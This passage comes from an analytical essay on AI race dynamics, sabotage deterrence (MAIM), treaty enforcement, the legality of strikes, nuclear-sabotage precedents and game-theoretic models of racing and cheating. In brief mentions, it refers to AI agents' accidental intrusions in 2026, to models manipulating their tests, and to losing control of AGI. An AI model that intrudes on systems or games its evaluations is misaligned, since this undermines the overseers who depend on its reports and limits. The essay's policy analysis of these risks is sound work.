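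*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raises another problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A government that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, just as it would in an attack, so it may as well continue and hope to be spared. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten something beyond the programme, and that makes a wider war more likely.

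Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. It could push a state towards less risky methods and make it spend money on protection instead of research. A state that ignored repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions, and others could then "justifiably consider sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja do not say what those steps are, but against a government determined to continue, the only ones left on their escalation ladder are open attacks and wider hostilities.

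*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an essay by Wildeford and Delaney, also criticises the scheme. Hendrycks and Khoja report two of its objections and reply to both. The first is that China and the United States are only months apart in AI, so neither may gain a decisive lead. They reply that automated research could turn a small lead into a large one. The second is that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation and clear attribution that supported nuclear deterrence. They reply that MAIM works by pre-emption, so the victim need not know who attacked. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an earlier case for MAIM published in TIME, had instead said that rival projects should "provoke retaliation".

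Attribution also matters because a state that finds its training run ruined may blame the wrong country. It could mistake an accidental intrusion, like those by OpenAI's agents in 2026, for the first step of an attack.

Rehman and colleagues also called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive" and warned of premature attacks based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja say this mistakes self-defence for aggression, because the danger comes from the bid for dominance. They are right that rivals would be tempted to attack even without such a doctrine. But a doctrine that encourages governments to prepare attacks could make an attack more likely, even if it was written to prevent war.

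In a review of the debate, Delaney put his own numbers on the argument, with the United States in the lead and China making the threats. He gave a 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American ASI to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thought it 60 per cent likely that China would delay American AI by at least six months, and then 60 per cent likely that the United States would back down. Treating these as largely independent, he arrived at

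0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25.

These are one person's guesses, as he says, but they show how a plan can be more likely to fail than succeed even if each step in its logic will probably hold.

### Should states protect their data centres?

RAND researchers have since proposed alternatives to threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry resilient, so that a rival would gain less by attacking it. They see danger in the belief that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurances, in place of threats of preventive war.

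Under MAIM, resilience can instead be destabilising. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable. The two positions make different assumptions about how much a lead in AI is worth. If a lead is valuable but not decisive, strong protection reduces tension because rivals don't need to attack and would achieve little by doing so. But if a lead would let one state dominate the rest, strong protection removes the milder options, and rivals must either use missiles or accept defeat.

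For the same reason, Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest level of computer security at AI laboratories. This would create a serious risk, because security weak enough to let a rival sabotage a model may also let the rival or a criminal group steal one.

### What a treaty would add

A treaty could supply much of what MAIM lacks. A country would cross the MIRI draft's limits of 10^24 FLOP and 16 unmonitored H100s long before it could automate AI research, and inspectors could check those limits at declared sites. MIRI's essay calls for red lines of this kind for chip factories and large concentrations of computers. A treaty would also give the accused country a chance to explain itself, and the accuser a series of milder measures to try before resorting to sabotage or force.

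The draft still lets each party decide whether to attack. Because of the veto, the United States and China would each have to judge alone whether to strike the other. Between those two, the treaty would work much as MAIM does, although the red line would be clearer and the evidence probably better.

Hendrycks and Khoja see mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which relies on the threat of sabotage, as compatible with a treaty. They think rivals would be unlikely to accept a halt without some means of detecting and stopping violations, and that the threat of sabotage could push reluctant states towards inspections. MAIM and MIRI's draft treaty differ mainly in the purpose of the threat. Delaney reads MAIM as a way for the United States and China to develop AI slowly and together, while the MIRI draft would stop them both.

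### Would an attack be legal?

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against one another. The Charter allows two main exceptions. The Security Council may authorise force to maintain peace, as it did in 1990 against Iraq's occupation of Kuwait, and Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs".

UN Security Council authorisation would be the safest legal basis for using force, but the veto rules it out against the five permanent members and probably against their close allies.

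Training a model is not an armed attack, but the United States and some other governments hold that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. They usually rely on a test that Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, set out in the early 1840s. He was responding to Britain's destruction in 1837 of the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. Webster insisted that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming", and leave no time for deliberation. A strike on a project that might produce a dangerous system in a year, which its owner might then use against others, would hardly pass this test.

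The MIRI draft argues that self-defence may have to come earlier because ASI would develop so quickly and threaten everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja go further, arguing that a bid for dominance through ASI can count as an act of war. They expect international norms to change once governments understand the stakes. Norms do change, but the precedents so far are discouraging. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, it claimed self-defence, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a violation of the UN Charter.

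Parties to a treaty could consent in advance to attacks on their own territory. Lawyers disagree about whether that consent would still be valid if the government objected at the time of the attack. Article 103 of the UN Charter also gives obligations under the Charter priority over those in any other treaty. States that had not joined the treaty would not have given this consent.

International law restricts the lower steps of the ladder less, and it has no general ban on espionage. The *Tallinn Manual*, a 2013 study of the law on cyber operations, classed Stuxnet as a use of force because it broke machines. Hackers who quietly spoiled a training run would break nothing, so their operation might not count as a use of force. It could then qualify as a countermeasure against a party in breach of a treaty. MAIM has a weaker legal basis than treaty enforcement even for mild sabotage, because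 without a treaty the rival would have committed no breach to justify a countermeasure.

MAIM also depends on threats. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful. A government that publicly threatened to bomb any rival's ASI project might therefore violate the UN Charter even if it never attacked.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

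Scher and colleagues cite several attacks on nuclear programmes as precedents for Protective Actions. All of them did damage, but their effect on the targeted countries' nuclear ambitions is much less clear.

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was about to start work. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq never rebuilt the reactor. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in 2011 that Osirak was poorly suited to producing plutonium for weapons and that Iraq had no organised weapons programme before the raid. Afterwards Saddam Hussein secretly began one with far more staff and money than before, the uranium programme that inspectors overlooked until 1991.

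Iraq still had no bomb ten years later, as the raid's defenders can point out, but it took a lost war and years of intrusive inspections to end its programme. The outcome is not always so bad. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria is not known to have tried again.

The United States and Israel reportedly created Stuxnet, a computer worm that ruined about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010 by making them spin until they broke. According to press reports, American officials later estimated that it delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Outside analysts were more sceptical, because Iran replaced the machines and its output of enriched uranium grew in 2010. Iran also built up its own hacking forces in the following years.

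A negotiated agreement achieved more for a time. Under a 2015 deal, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and shipped out most of its enriched uranium. American officials calculated that its breakout time grew from two or three months to about a year. Sanctions and the threat of attack probably helped persuade Iran to sign, so the agreement also gives some support to the claim that pressure can lead to inspections. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped complying.

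Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025 and killed several of its nuclear scientists. Nine days later American aircraft struck Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. A leaked early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by a few months. The Pentagon later put the delay at one to two years. Before the attack Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if it enriched the material further. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer confirm where this uranium was.

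The June 2025 strikes did not resolve the dispute, and on 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump urged Iranians to take over their government. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases, and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for Gulf oil. A ceasefire followed in April, but inspectors had still not accounted for the enriched uranium.

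| Attack | Direct damage | Delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | One reactor | Permanent for the reactor; disputed for the bomb | A larger, secret Iraqi programme |
| Stuxnet, 2009–2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges | Two years at most; sceptics say far less | Iran replaced the machines and expanded its hacking forces |
| Iran, June 2025 | Three main nuclear sites | A few months to two years | Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors |
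| Iran, from February 2026 | Military, nuclear and government targets across the country | No reliable public estimate | A regional war and a ceasefire in April |

A Protective Action under the MIRI draft could escalate as the attacks on Iran did. Within nine months, the attackers went from striking particular facilities to fighting a war in which one of them called for a change of government. The draft would forbid a Protective Action aimed at changing a government, but only the council could enforce that rule, and the United States would have a veto on the council.

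These cases can also be misleading. Governments attack the programmes that worry them most, so a government whose programme survives an attack may have been unusually determined from the start. The cases also cannot show how many governments never began a programme because they feared a raid.

### What would be different about AI?

Bombing a reactor or centrifuge hall can destroy years of work, but bombing a data centre after training ended would destroy the computers and probably not the model. A trained model is a file that can be stored elsewhere. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and takes up about 670 gigabytes in 8-bit form, which fits on a single portable drive. The bombing of Iran similarly left its enriched uranium unaccounted for. The state would still need chips to run its AGI, but far fewer than it needed for training. An attacker would therefore have to strike before training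 finished, when the evidence is weakest.

Data centres are easier targets than Iran's deepest nuclear facilities. Fordow lies under tens of metres of rock, and the United States dropped twelve of its largest conventional bombs on it. Most AI data centres are thin-walled buildings with exposed cooling equipment and a few power connections. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain and knocked some cloud services offline. Such attacks could also disrupt hospitals and banks, which may rely on the same buildings as an AI laboratory. Delaney suggests building AI data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate.

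The effects of an attack on chips could also last longer than those of the raid on Osirak. Iraq could pursue the bomb by another route with equipment it largely made itself, but most countries cannot make advanced AI chips. If other states bombed such a country's data centres and then refused to sell it replacements, it might need many years to recover. China could recover sooner with chips from its own factories, and a state that had spread its chips over twenty small sites might lose only the ones its attackers had found.

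The largest difference is that the states most likely to break the treaty have nuclear weapons. Iraq, Syria and Iran had none, and no state has bombed the main weapons programme of a country that already had them. Governments have been cautious even with countries that were only close to building a bomb. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test, but President Lyndon Johnson decided against it. An American attack on a Chinese data centre today, or a Chinese attack on an American one, would be far more dangerous.

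### The risk of war against the risk of AGI

Whether an attack is worth it depends on four quantities. Let *p* be the chance that the project leads to catastrophe if nobody attacks it, *r* the share of that risk that an attack would remove, *w* the chance that the attack starts a nuclear war, and *k* how bad such a war would be compared with the catastrophe. Leaving aside the attack's other costs, it reduces the expected harm only if

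*p* × *r* > *w* × *k*.

Suppose the project carries a 10 per cent risk of human extinction, and an attack would remove a quarter of that risk by delaying the project. The attack would then lower the risk of extinction by 2.5 percentage points. If nuclear war would be as bad as extinction, the attack makes sense only if the chance of it causing such a war is below 2.5 per cent. If nuclear war would be a tenth as bad, because many people would survive, the attacker could accept a chance of up to 25 per cent. These figures are only illustrations, and nobody can measure any of the four quantities.

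The formula does show where people disagree. The notes to the earlier draft treaty, on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, compare the danger of a single ASI to that of a "mass thermonuclear exchange". That comparison puts *k* at about 1, so only someone who thinks catastrophe very likely, as Yudkowsky does, could justify a serious risk of nuclear war. At a 90 per cent risk of catastrophe, the same attack would justify up to about a 22 per cent chance of war.

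Much also depends on *r*, which people discuss less. If the attacker is racing to build AGI itself, destroying a rival's project removes little of the danger and may only change who causes it. If the delay gives two governments time to agree on inspections, or researchers time to make the systems safer, the attack could remove a good deal of the danger. An attack would therefore be easier to justify if the attacker had stopped its own programme, as the MIRI draft requires, than if it were trying to protect its lead.

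A limited attack on a state with no nuclear weapons and no nuclear-armed protector could be justified if sanctions had failed and the evidence was strong, because the risk of war, *w*, would be small. An open attack on the United States or China is very hard to justify at the risk levels most experts give. Covert sabotage would carry less risk of war but would probably also buy less time.

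## Would a state be deterred, and would others race if it were not?

A treaty deters a government that expects to end up worse off if it cheats. That expectation depends on the chance of discovery, the size of the penalty, how dangerous the government thinks AGI is, and what it believes its rivals are doing. A treaty could survive a breach by a small state, but a breach by the United States or China would probably destroy it unless the other parties had already agreed how to respond and still had time to do so.

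### A model of the choice to cheat

Suppose a government is considering a secret AGI programme. Let *p* be the chance that other states stop it in time, and *L* the penalty the government then suffers. If nobody stops the programme, the government loses control of its AGI with probability *d*, at a cost of *D*. Otherwise it gains *G* from being the only state with AGI. If complying is worth zero, cheating pays when

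(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *d*) × *G* − *d* × *D*] > *p* × *L*.

The part in square brackets is the value of a finished programme. All the numbers that follow are invented. Let *G* be 100, *L* 50 and *D* 500. A government that sees no risk of losing control values a finished programme at 100, so it is deterred only if the chance of being stopped exceeds 100 ÷ 150, or 67 per cent. If it puts the risk at 10 per cent, the value falls to 90 − 50 = 40 and the threshold to 40 ÷ 90, or 44 per cent. At 20 per cent the value is 80 − 100 = −20, so the government would expect to lose by cheating even if it had no chance of being stopped.

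| Believed risk of losing control | Value of a finished programme | Chance of being stopped needed to deter, penalty 50 | The same, penalty 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 67% | 50% |
| 10% | 40 | 44% | 29% |
| 15% | 10 | 17% | 9% |
| 20% | −20 | None | None |

In this example, convincing a government that the risk is 10 per cent deters it more than doubling the penalty would. Beliefs about control therefore matter as much as inspection. With these numbers, a government that believes the risk is above about 17 per cent gains nothing by cheating, and estimates from people who take the danger seriously fall on both sides of that figure. Scher and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, and Bengio, who said 20 per cent in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks loss of control is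 more likely than not under race conditions, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

The model also implies that if safety researchers learn to control AGI reliably, *d* falls and a secret programme becomes more attractive, so the treaty has to rely more on inspectors.

### What the model leaves out

The most important omission is the rival, because complying is not worth zero if another state may be cheating too. Take the government that puts the risk of losing control at 20 per cent, and suppose it also sees a 20 per cent chance that a rival will secretly build AGI first. If it thinks that would be as bad as losing control, complying is worth −0.2 × 500 = −100. A finished programme that forestalls the rival is still worth −20. If other states stop the programme, the government pays the penalty and still faces the rival, which comes to −150. It will now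 cheat unless the chance of being stopped exceeds

(100 − 20) ÷ (150 − 20) ≈ 62 per cent.

Fear of a rival can tempt a government to cheat when it otherwise never would. Inspections help by making a secret programme of its own riskier and by giving it less reason to fear one elsewhere.

In the model, the penalty is certain once other states have stopped the programme. In practice, a great power might face a small penalty or none. If the penalty were worth only 10, a government with no fear of losing control of its AGI would cheat unless the chance of being stopped exceeded 91 per cent. The model also includes only the losses that the government cares about. An uncontrolled AGI would endanger every country, so a government that thinks only of its own people, or of its own survival in office, will take risks that the rest of the world would not accept.

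### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions that make a state want to race for ASI also make the race dangerous for that state. For the sake of argument, they accept the usual case for racing, which assumes that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival.

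One risk of racing is war. A rival that expects ASI to cancel its nuclear deterrent has good reason to attack the project before it is finished, which is also the reasoning behind MAIM. The racing state is safe from this only if its rivals do not understand ASI, do not know about the project, or expect to win themselves. In the first case there is nobody to race against, the second is unlikely because a project of that size would be very hard to hide, and in the third the race is too close for anyone to slow down for safety. Spies could also steal the results, in which case the state would have funded its rival's ASI.

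The risk of losing control rises too. Other states could keep up with gradual progress, so only a very fast leap is likely to produce a decisive advantage, and that leaves the least time to work out how to control the system. Even if the project succeeded, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions. In the United States, this could end the democracy the project was meant to defend.

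Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will. In their example, both states get 10 if they hold back and 1 if they race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round, evidently by mistake, because holding back would then always be best.) A state that gives its rival a chance *q* of holding back should hold back too if

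10*q* > 2*q* + (1 − *q*), which means *q* > 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

This is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still prevent a race. But the low figure depends on treating defeat as only slightly worse than a shared race, with scores of 0 and 1. If ASI gives a decisive advantage, defeat is a disaster. With defeat at −100, a state has to be 93 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. If a shared race is nearly as bad, at −90, the figure falls to 56 per cent. So the argument works only on leaders who believe the race itself would probably ruin them.

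### Do leaders fear the race or the rival?

Katzke and Futerman describe how a government could knowingly risk losing control of ASI. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds ASI, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI if it does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Hendrycks and his co-authors, who compared such reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated defeat as worse than the risk of nuclear war.

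Leaders may also not believe in the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss ASI as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. Such disbelief makes a preventive war less likely, but it also removes the fear that is supposed to stop them from racing. Trump has written, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Even people who take the danger seriously often fear a rival's victory. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments, although the company's head has since called for the industry to slow down.

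Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad losing control would have to seem before two rivals both stopped. They assume that a racing state has a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Under their formula, two equally advanced states in a winner-takes-all race, with little doubt about what ASI requires, both race if losing control seems less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each holds back only if it expects the other to. Above about 8.9 times, each stops even if the other continues.

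The state that is behind is harder to keep in a joint halt. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states took the same precautions. The leader would then always keep to the halt, but the other state would do so only above a threshold of about 3.6. On this model, China would currently have more reason to cheat than the United States, because taking fewer precautions is its best chance of catching up.

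The model allows only one decision and assumes that both states see the same costs. Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes. This is decent evidence of what scientists and the public think, but weak evidence of what heads of state think. One co-author, Anthony Aguirre, campaigns for limits on AI.

A threat to restart the race can also deter cheating. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that repeatedly choose between careful and accelerated development. Each may threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates once. The threat works well when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and steady cooperation benefits each country more than steady racing, because a cheat would lose the benefits of cooperation for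 a long time. It works much less well when AGI seems close, because a cheat may build AGI before the punishment has any effect. A treaty that relied on this threat would therefore deter cheating least when AGI seemed close, which is also when a breach would be most dangerous.

### From suspicion to an open race

Other states would probably learn of a breach gradually, through an unexplained shipment or a defector's story. Cautious governments would start to hedge before anyone could prove the breach, preparing to build AGI quickly without yet breaking the treaty. Japan has long been the standard example of nuclear hedging, because it has several tonnes of separated plutonium under international inspection but no bomb.

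Hedging against a rival's breach is easy to mistake for cheating. This is a case of what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer often make others feel less safe, and they respond in ways that confirm its fears. Abraham and colleagues note that the problem is worst when defensive and offensive preparations look alike. A government that bought chips, hired AI engineers and built a power line to an empty site might be preparing for a rival to break the treaty or planning to break it itself.

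Idle chips are the most important hedge. Because the MIRI draft leaves states their chips, a government could expel the inspectors and start training at once. A million H100s at half of peak speed could match Grok 4's training run in

5 × 10^26 ÷ (4.95 × 10^20) ≈ 1 million seconds, or about 12 days,

if they worked together efficiently. By IFP's forecast, China had computing power equal to more than four times that many chips in 2026. Everybody would know about the breach on the first day, but few of the responses available to other states take effect within 12 days.

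Research done secretly in advance would shorten the time further. If a small secret team kept up the recent threefold yearly improvement in training methods for three years, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could complete in about four days a training run that would otherwise take 117. Other states might not find out until the training began.

A false alarm can do as much damage as a real breach, because governments respond to what they believe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in a given year there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is running a secret programme. Inspectors notice 80 per cent of real programmes and raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of innocent years. The chance that an alarm is real is

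0.05 × 0.8 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30 per cent.

Seven alarms in ten would be false, even with quite good inspectors. If the accuser responded to a false alarm by starting its own programme, the wrongly accused state would then have a real reason to race. Something similar happened in the Cold War. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, but the United States went on to deploy a thousand Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its own force in turn.

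The law would do little to slow a race, because states would have the right to suspend the treaty after a serious breach, which could make several national AGI programmes lawful at once. A government that waited for better evidence would risk losing ground to rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.

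One breach does not always cause a general race. When North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb, neither South Korea nor Japan followed, though both could have. They had American protection, and North Korea's bomb did not let it dominate them. A small state with a modest illegal cluster might likewise provoke sanctions and little else. The danger of a race is much greater if the violator could soon have an AGI that nobody else can match.

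### The end of the naval treaties

The treaties that limited battleships between the world wars show that arms control can collapse through suspicion and preparation as well as open defiance. The Washington treaty of 1922 allowed Britain and the United States five tons of battleships each for every three it allowed Japan. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and Japan left the treaty legally by giving the required two years' notice in December 1934.

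Japan had already begun preparing in case the limits ended. It built cruisers with 6-inch guns, as the rules required, but designed them so that the navy could later fit 8-inch ones. It also laid down submarine support ships that were quickly convertible into aircraft carriers. In October 1934, before Japan gave notice of withdrawal, its navy asked for studies of a giant battleship. These preparations were the naval equivalent of idle chips and stored research. Britain also had designs ready, and started building two new battleships on 1 January 1937, the day after the old limits expired.

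Britain, the United States and France tried to save part of the system. In 1936 they agreed to limit battleships to 35,000 tons, with a clause that let them build larger ones if an outside power did. Early in 1938 they asked Japan whether it was exceeding that size. Japan refused to answer, and in June the three countries raised the limit to 45,000 tons. They were right to be suspicious, but they underestimated the size of Japan's ships. The *Yamato*, which Japan was building behind screens, came to about 64,000 tons.

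The collapse of the naval limits did not by itself cause the Pacific war, since Japan left the treaties partly because it already wanted to dominate East Asia. Japan also considered the ratio behind the limits humiliating, and a treaty that froze the American lead in AI might cause similar resentment in China. The main difference is that rivals might have only weeks to respond to an AGI breakout, whereas the *Yamato* took four years to build, which gave Japan's rivals time to argue, ask questions and build ships of their own.

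### Containing a single breach

The clause in the 1936 treaty is a useful precedent because it let the other parties respond without abandoning every limit. An AI treaty could set out similar steps for when a state refuses to explain a suspicious site. The other parties might first increase monitoring, then restrict that state's access to chips, and only then raise their own training cap by a fixed factor for a limited time, with inspectors still present. Each government would know that the others' response was limited. The drawback is that every increase in the cap brings somebody closer to AGI.

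Wagman wants states to agree in advance on warning signs that would oblige them to slow or pause particular kinds of work. Her examples include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual growth in computing. Governments would find it easier to agree on this list before a crisis than during one. They would also need to agree on who decides that a sign has appeared. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the AI Futures Project's Plan A for describing in detail how governments would see each other's computing while giving them no procedures for making decisions.

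More time before a breakout would make all these responses more useful. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, and each keeps its newest computers on territory the other can reach. A government that broke the deal would probably lose those computers before it could use them. This arrangement protects against a sudden grab for declared chips, but not against secret research. A reader of the scenario pointed out that if the two governments learned of a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware, either could break the deal without the other noticing.

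Destroying chips would also buy time, but it would make any hidden ones more valuable. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100s would be about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Epoch has counted. If states destroyed nearly all the others, the same cluster could be the most powerful in the world.

Sharing benefits such as medicines, cheap computing and access to research would give states more to lose. In the model of cheating, a violator that forfeits these benefits faces a larger penalty *L*. But agreeing on how to share them is hard. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A would attract China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, and that Washington would probably find these concessions unacceptable. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment.

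If a breach ended the ban, the remaining parties could avoid a race among themselves by starting a joint project like MAGIC. They would have to agree on its site, staff and ownership beforehand, because they would have little time to negotiate in the weeks after a breakout. But a joint project that was ready to start would be a hedge against the ban failing, and a state outside it might see it as a threat. In 1946 American advisers faced a similar problem when they proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear plants. They wanted to spread the plants among several countries, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would gain no great advantage. This would also have put usable plants within reach of several governments.

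As a more modest fallback, states could keep sharing safety research even after the limits have gone. Rendall and colleagues think this might succeed where other forms of cooperation fail, and it would make whoever built ASI first more likely to know how to control it. A state could also respond to a breach by protecting itself instead of racing. Frelinger and Mueller recommend that the United States prepare to counter its adversaries' new military uses of AI, whichever country leads in AI development. How well that would work depends on whether defences can keep up with a rival's AGI, which nobody can test in advance.

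## Does racing make catastrophe more likely?

Racing probably makes catastrophe more likely, mainly because a developer in a hurry takes less care. Most formal models of AI races support this, as do some of the leading laboratories' actions in 2026. But the effect depends heavily on how close the race is and how much each side fears the other's victory, and under some conditions it disappears. Nobody has measured how much a breach of an AI treaty would add to the risk.

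### Four routes to catastrophe

A race could lead to a loss of control if a developer trains and uses an AGI before anyone knows how to control it. Testing a model and fixing the problems found both take time, so a developer that fears losing is tempted to cut both short. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control the new danger, since defeat and war were already risks in earlier arms races.

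A race could also lead to war in ways other than an attack on a rival's data centres. Rendall and colleagues expect it to push armed forces to automate more decisions, perhaps even the launch of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system, built to order a counterattack if the country's leaders were dead, is a partial precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win a war. But arms races do not always end in war. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reviews studies that found a link to war only for some kinds of arms race, and none for short bursts of rapid arming.

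Racing could also lead to theft and misuse, because a state that rushes to build a model may not take the time to secure it. In 2017 hackers published EternalBlue, an intrusion tool that the US National Security Agency had kept secret. Within weeks other hackers used it to spread WannaCry, malware that disrupted British hospitals. More AGI projects would mean more models to steal. But a race also gives each government a strong reason to guard its model from rivals, so the overall effect of racing on theft is unclear.

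Finally, Katzke and Futerman warn that a project that works as intended could concentrate power in a few hands. A close rival makes this less likely, because it can resist the winner. Merging all projects into one could therefore lower the risk of losing control of the AI while raising the risk of tyranny.

### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of how racing affects safety. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is assigned a random capability between 0 and *µ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works safely with probability equal to its chosen *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

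A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. The parameter *µ* sets how much skill matters in the race. If *µ* is large, a team gains little by taking fewer precautions. If *µ* is close to 0, taking fewer precautions decides the race, and no team takes any.

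Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the situation in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is simplest when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Suppose all teams have chosen safety *s*, and one lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing, so it gains *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the extra danger costs it *ε*/*n*. The team stops cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which gives

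*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*),

or full safety if that number exceeds 1.

With two teams, *µ* = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of *s* = 1/2 and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, *s* falls to 1/5 and the risk rises to 80 per cent. With two teams but *e* = 0.5, both choose full safety and the risk disappears.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', the weak teams cut the most corners, because they can hardly win otherwise. A team with capability *x* chooses

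*s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

In the example with two hostile teams, a team with capability *x* has a safety level of *x*/2. The more capable team always wins. Its average capability is 2/3, so its average safety level is 1/3 and the risk of catastrophe is 67 per cent.

If everybody knows everything, the leading team's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ:

*s* = Δ/*e*, again up to 1.

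The average lead between two teams is 1/3, so with *e* = 1 the risk is again 67 per cent. The table applies the formulas to other cases, all with *µ* = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

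In this model, more teams and more enmity generally raise the risk of catastrophe. The risk is lowest when teams know nothing about any team's capability, because a team that doesn't know whether it is ahead or behind has less reason to gamble. Adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal (*µ* = 10, *e* = 1) and each team knows only its own capability. Going from two teams to five then reduces the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent, because only weak teams take chances and five teams are unlikely all to be weak.

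These percentages depend on the assumption that a team without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, which nobody knows to be true, so they are not forecasts of what AGI would do. The teams in the model also make only one choice, and cannot pause or agree to stop. The model is more useful for showing which changes would reduce the risk. Armstrong and colleagues recommend merging teams, building trust between them, and favouring lines of research in which cutting corners brings little advantage.

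### When the race is close

In the Armstrong model, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck and measure how "decisive" the race is, meaning how strongly a small lead in performance determines the winner. In a less decisive race, a state gains little by cutting corners because it may lose anyway. The risk of catastrophe therefore usually rises as the race becomes more decisive.

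The effect of openness also depends on how decisive a lead is. Open races are safer than secret ones when luck matters, because states that can see they are far apart compete less. But openness is more dangerous when even a tiny lead settles the outcome, because two states that can see they are level will sacrifice safety to get ahead. Nobody knows how decisive a lead would be in a race to AGI.

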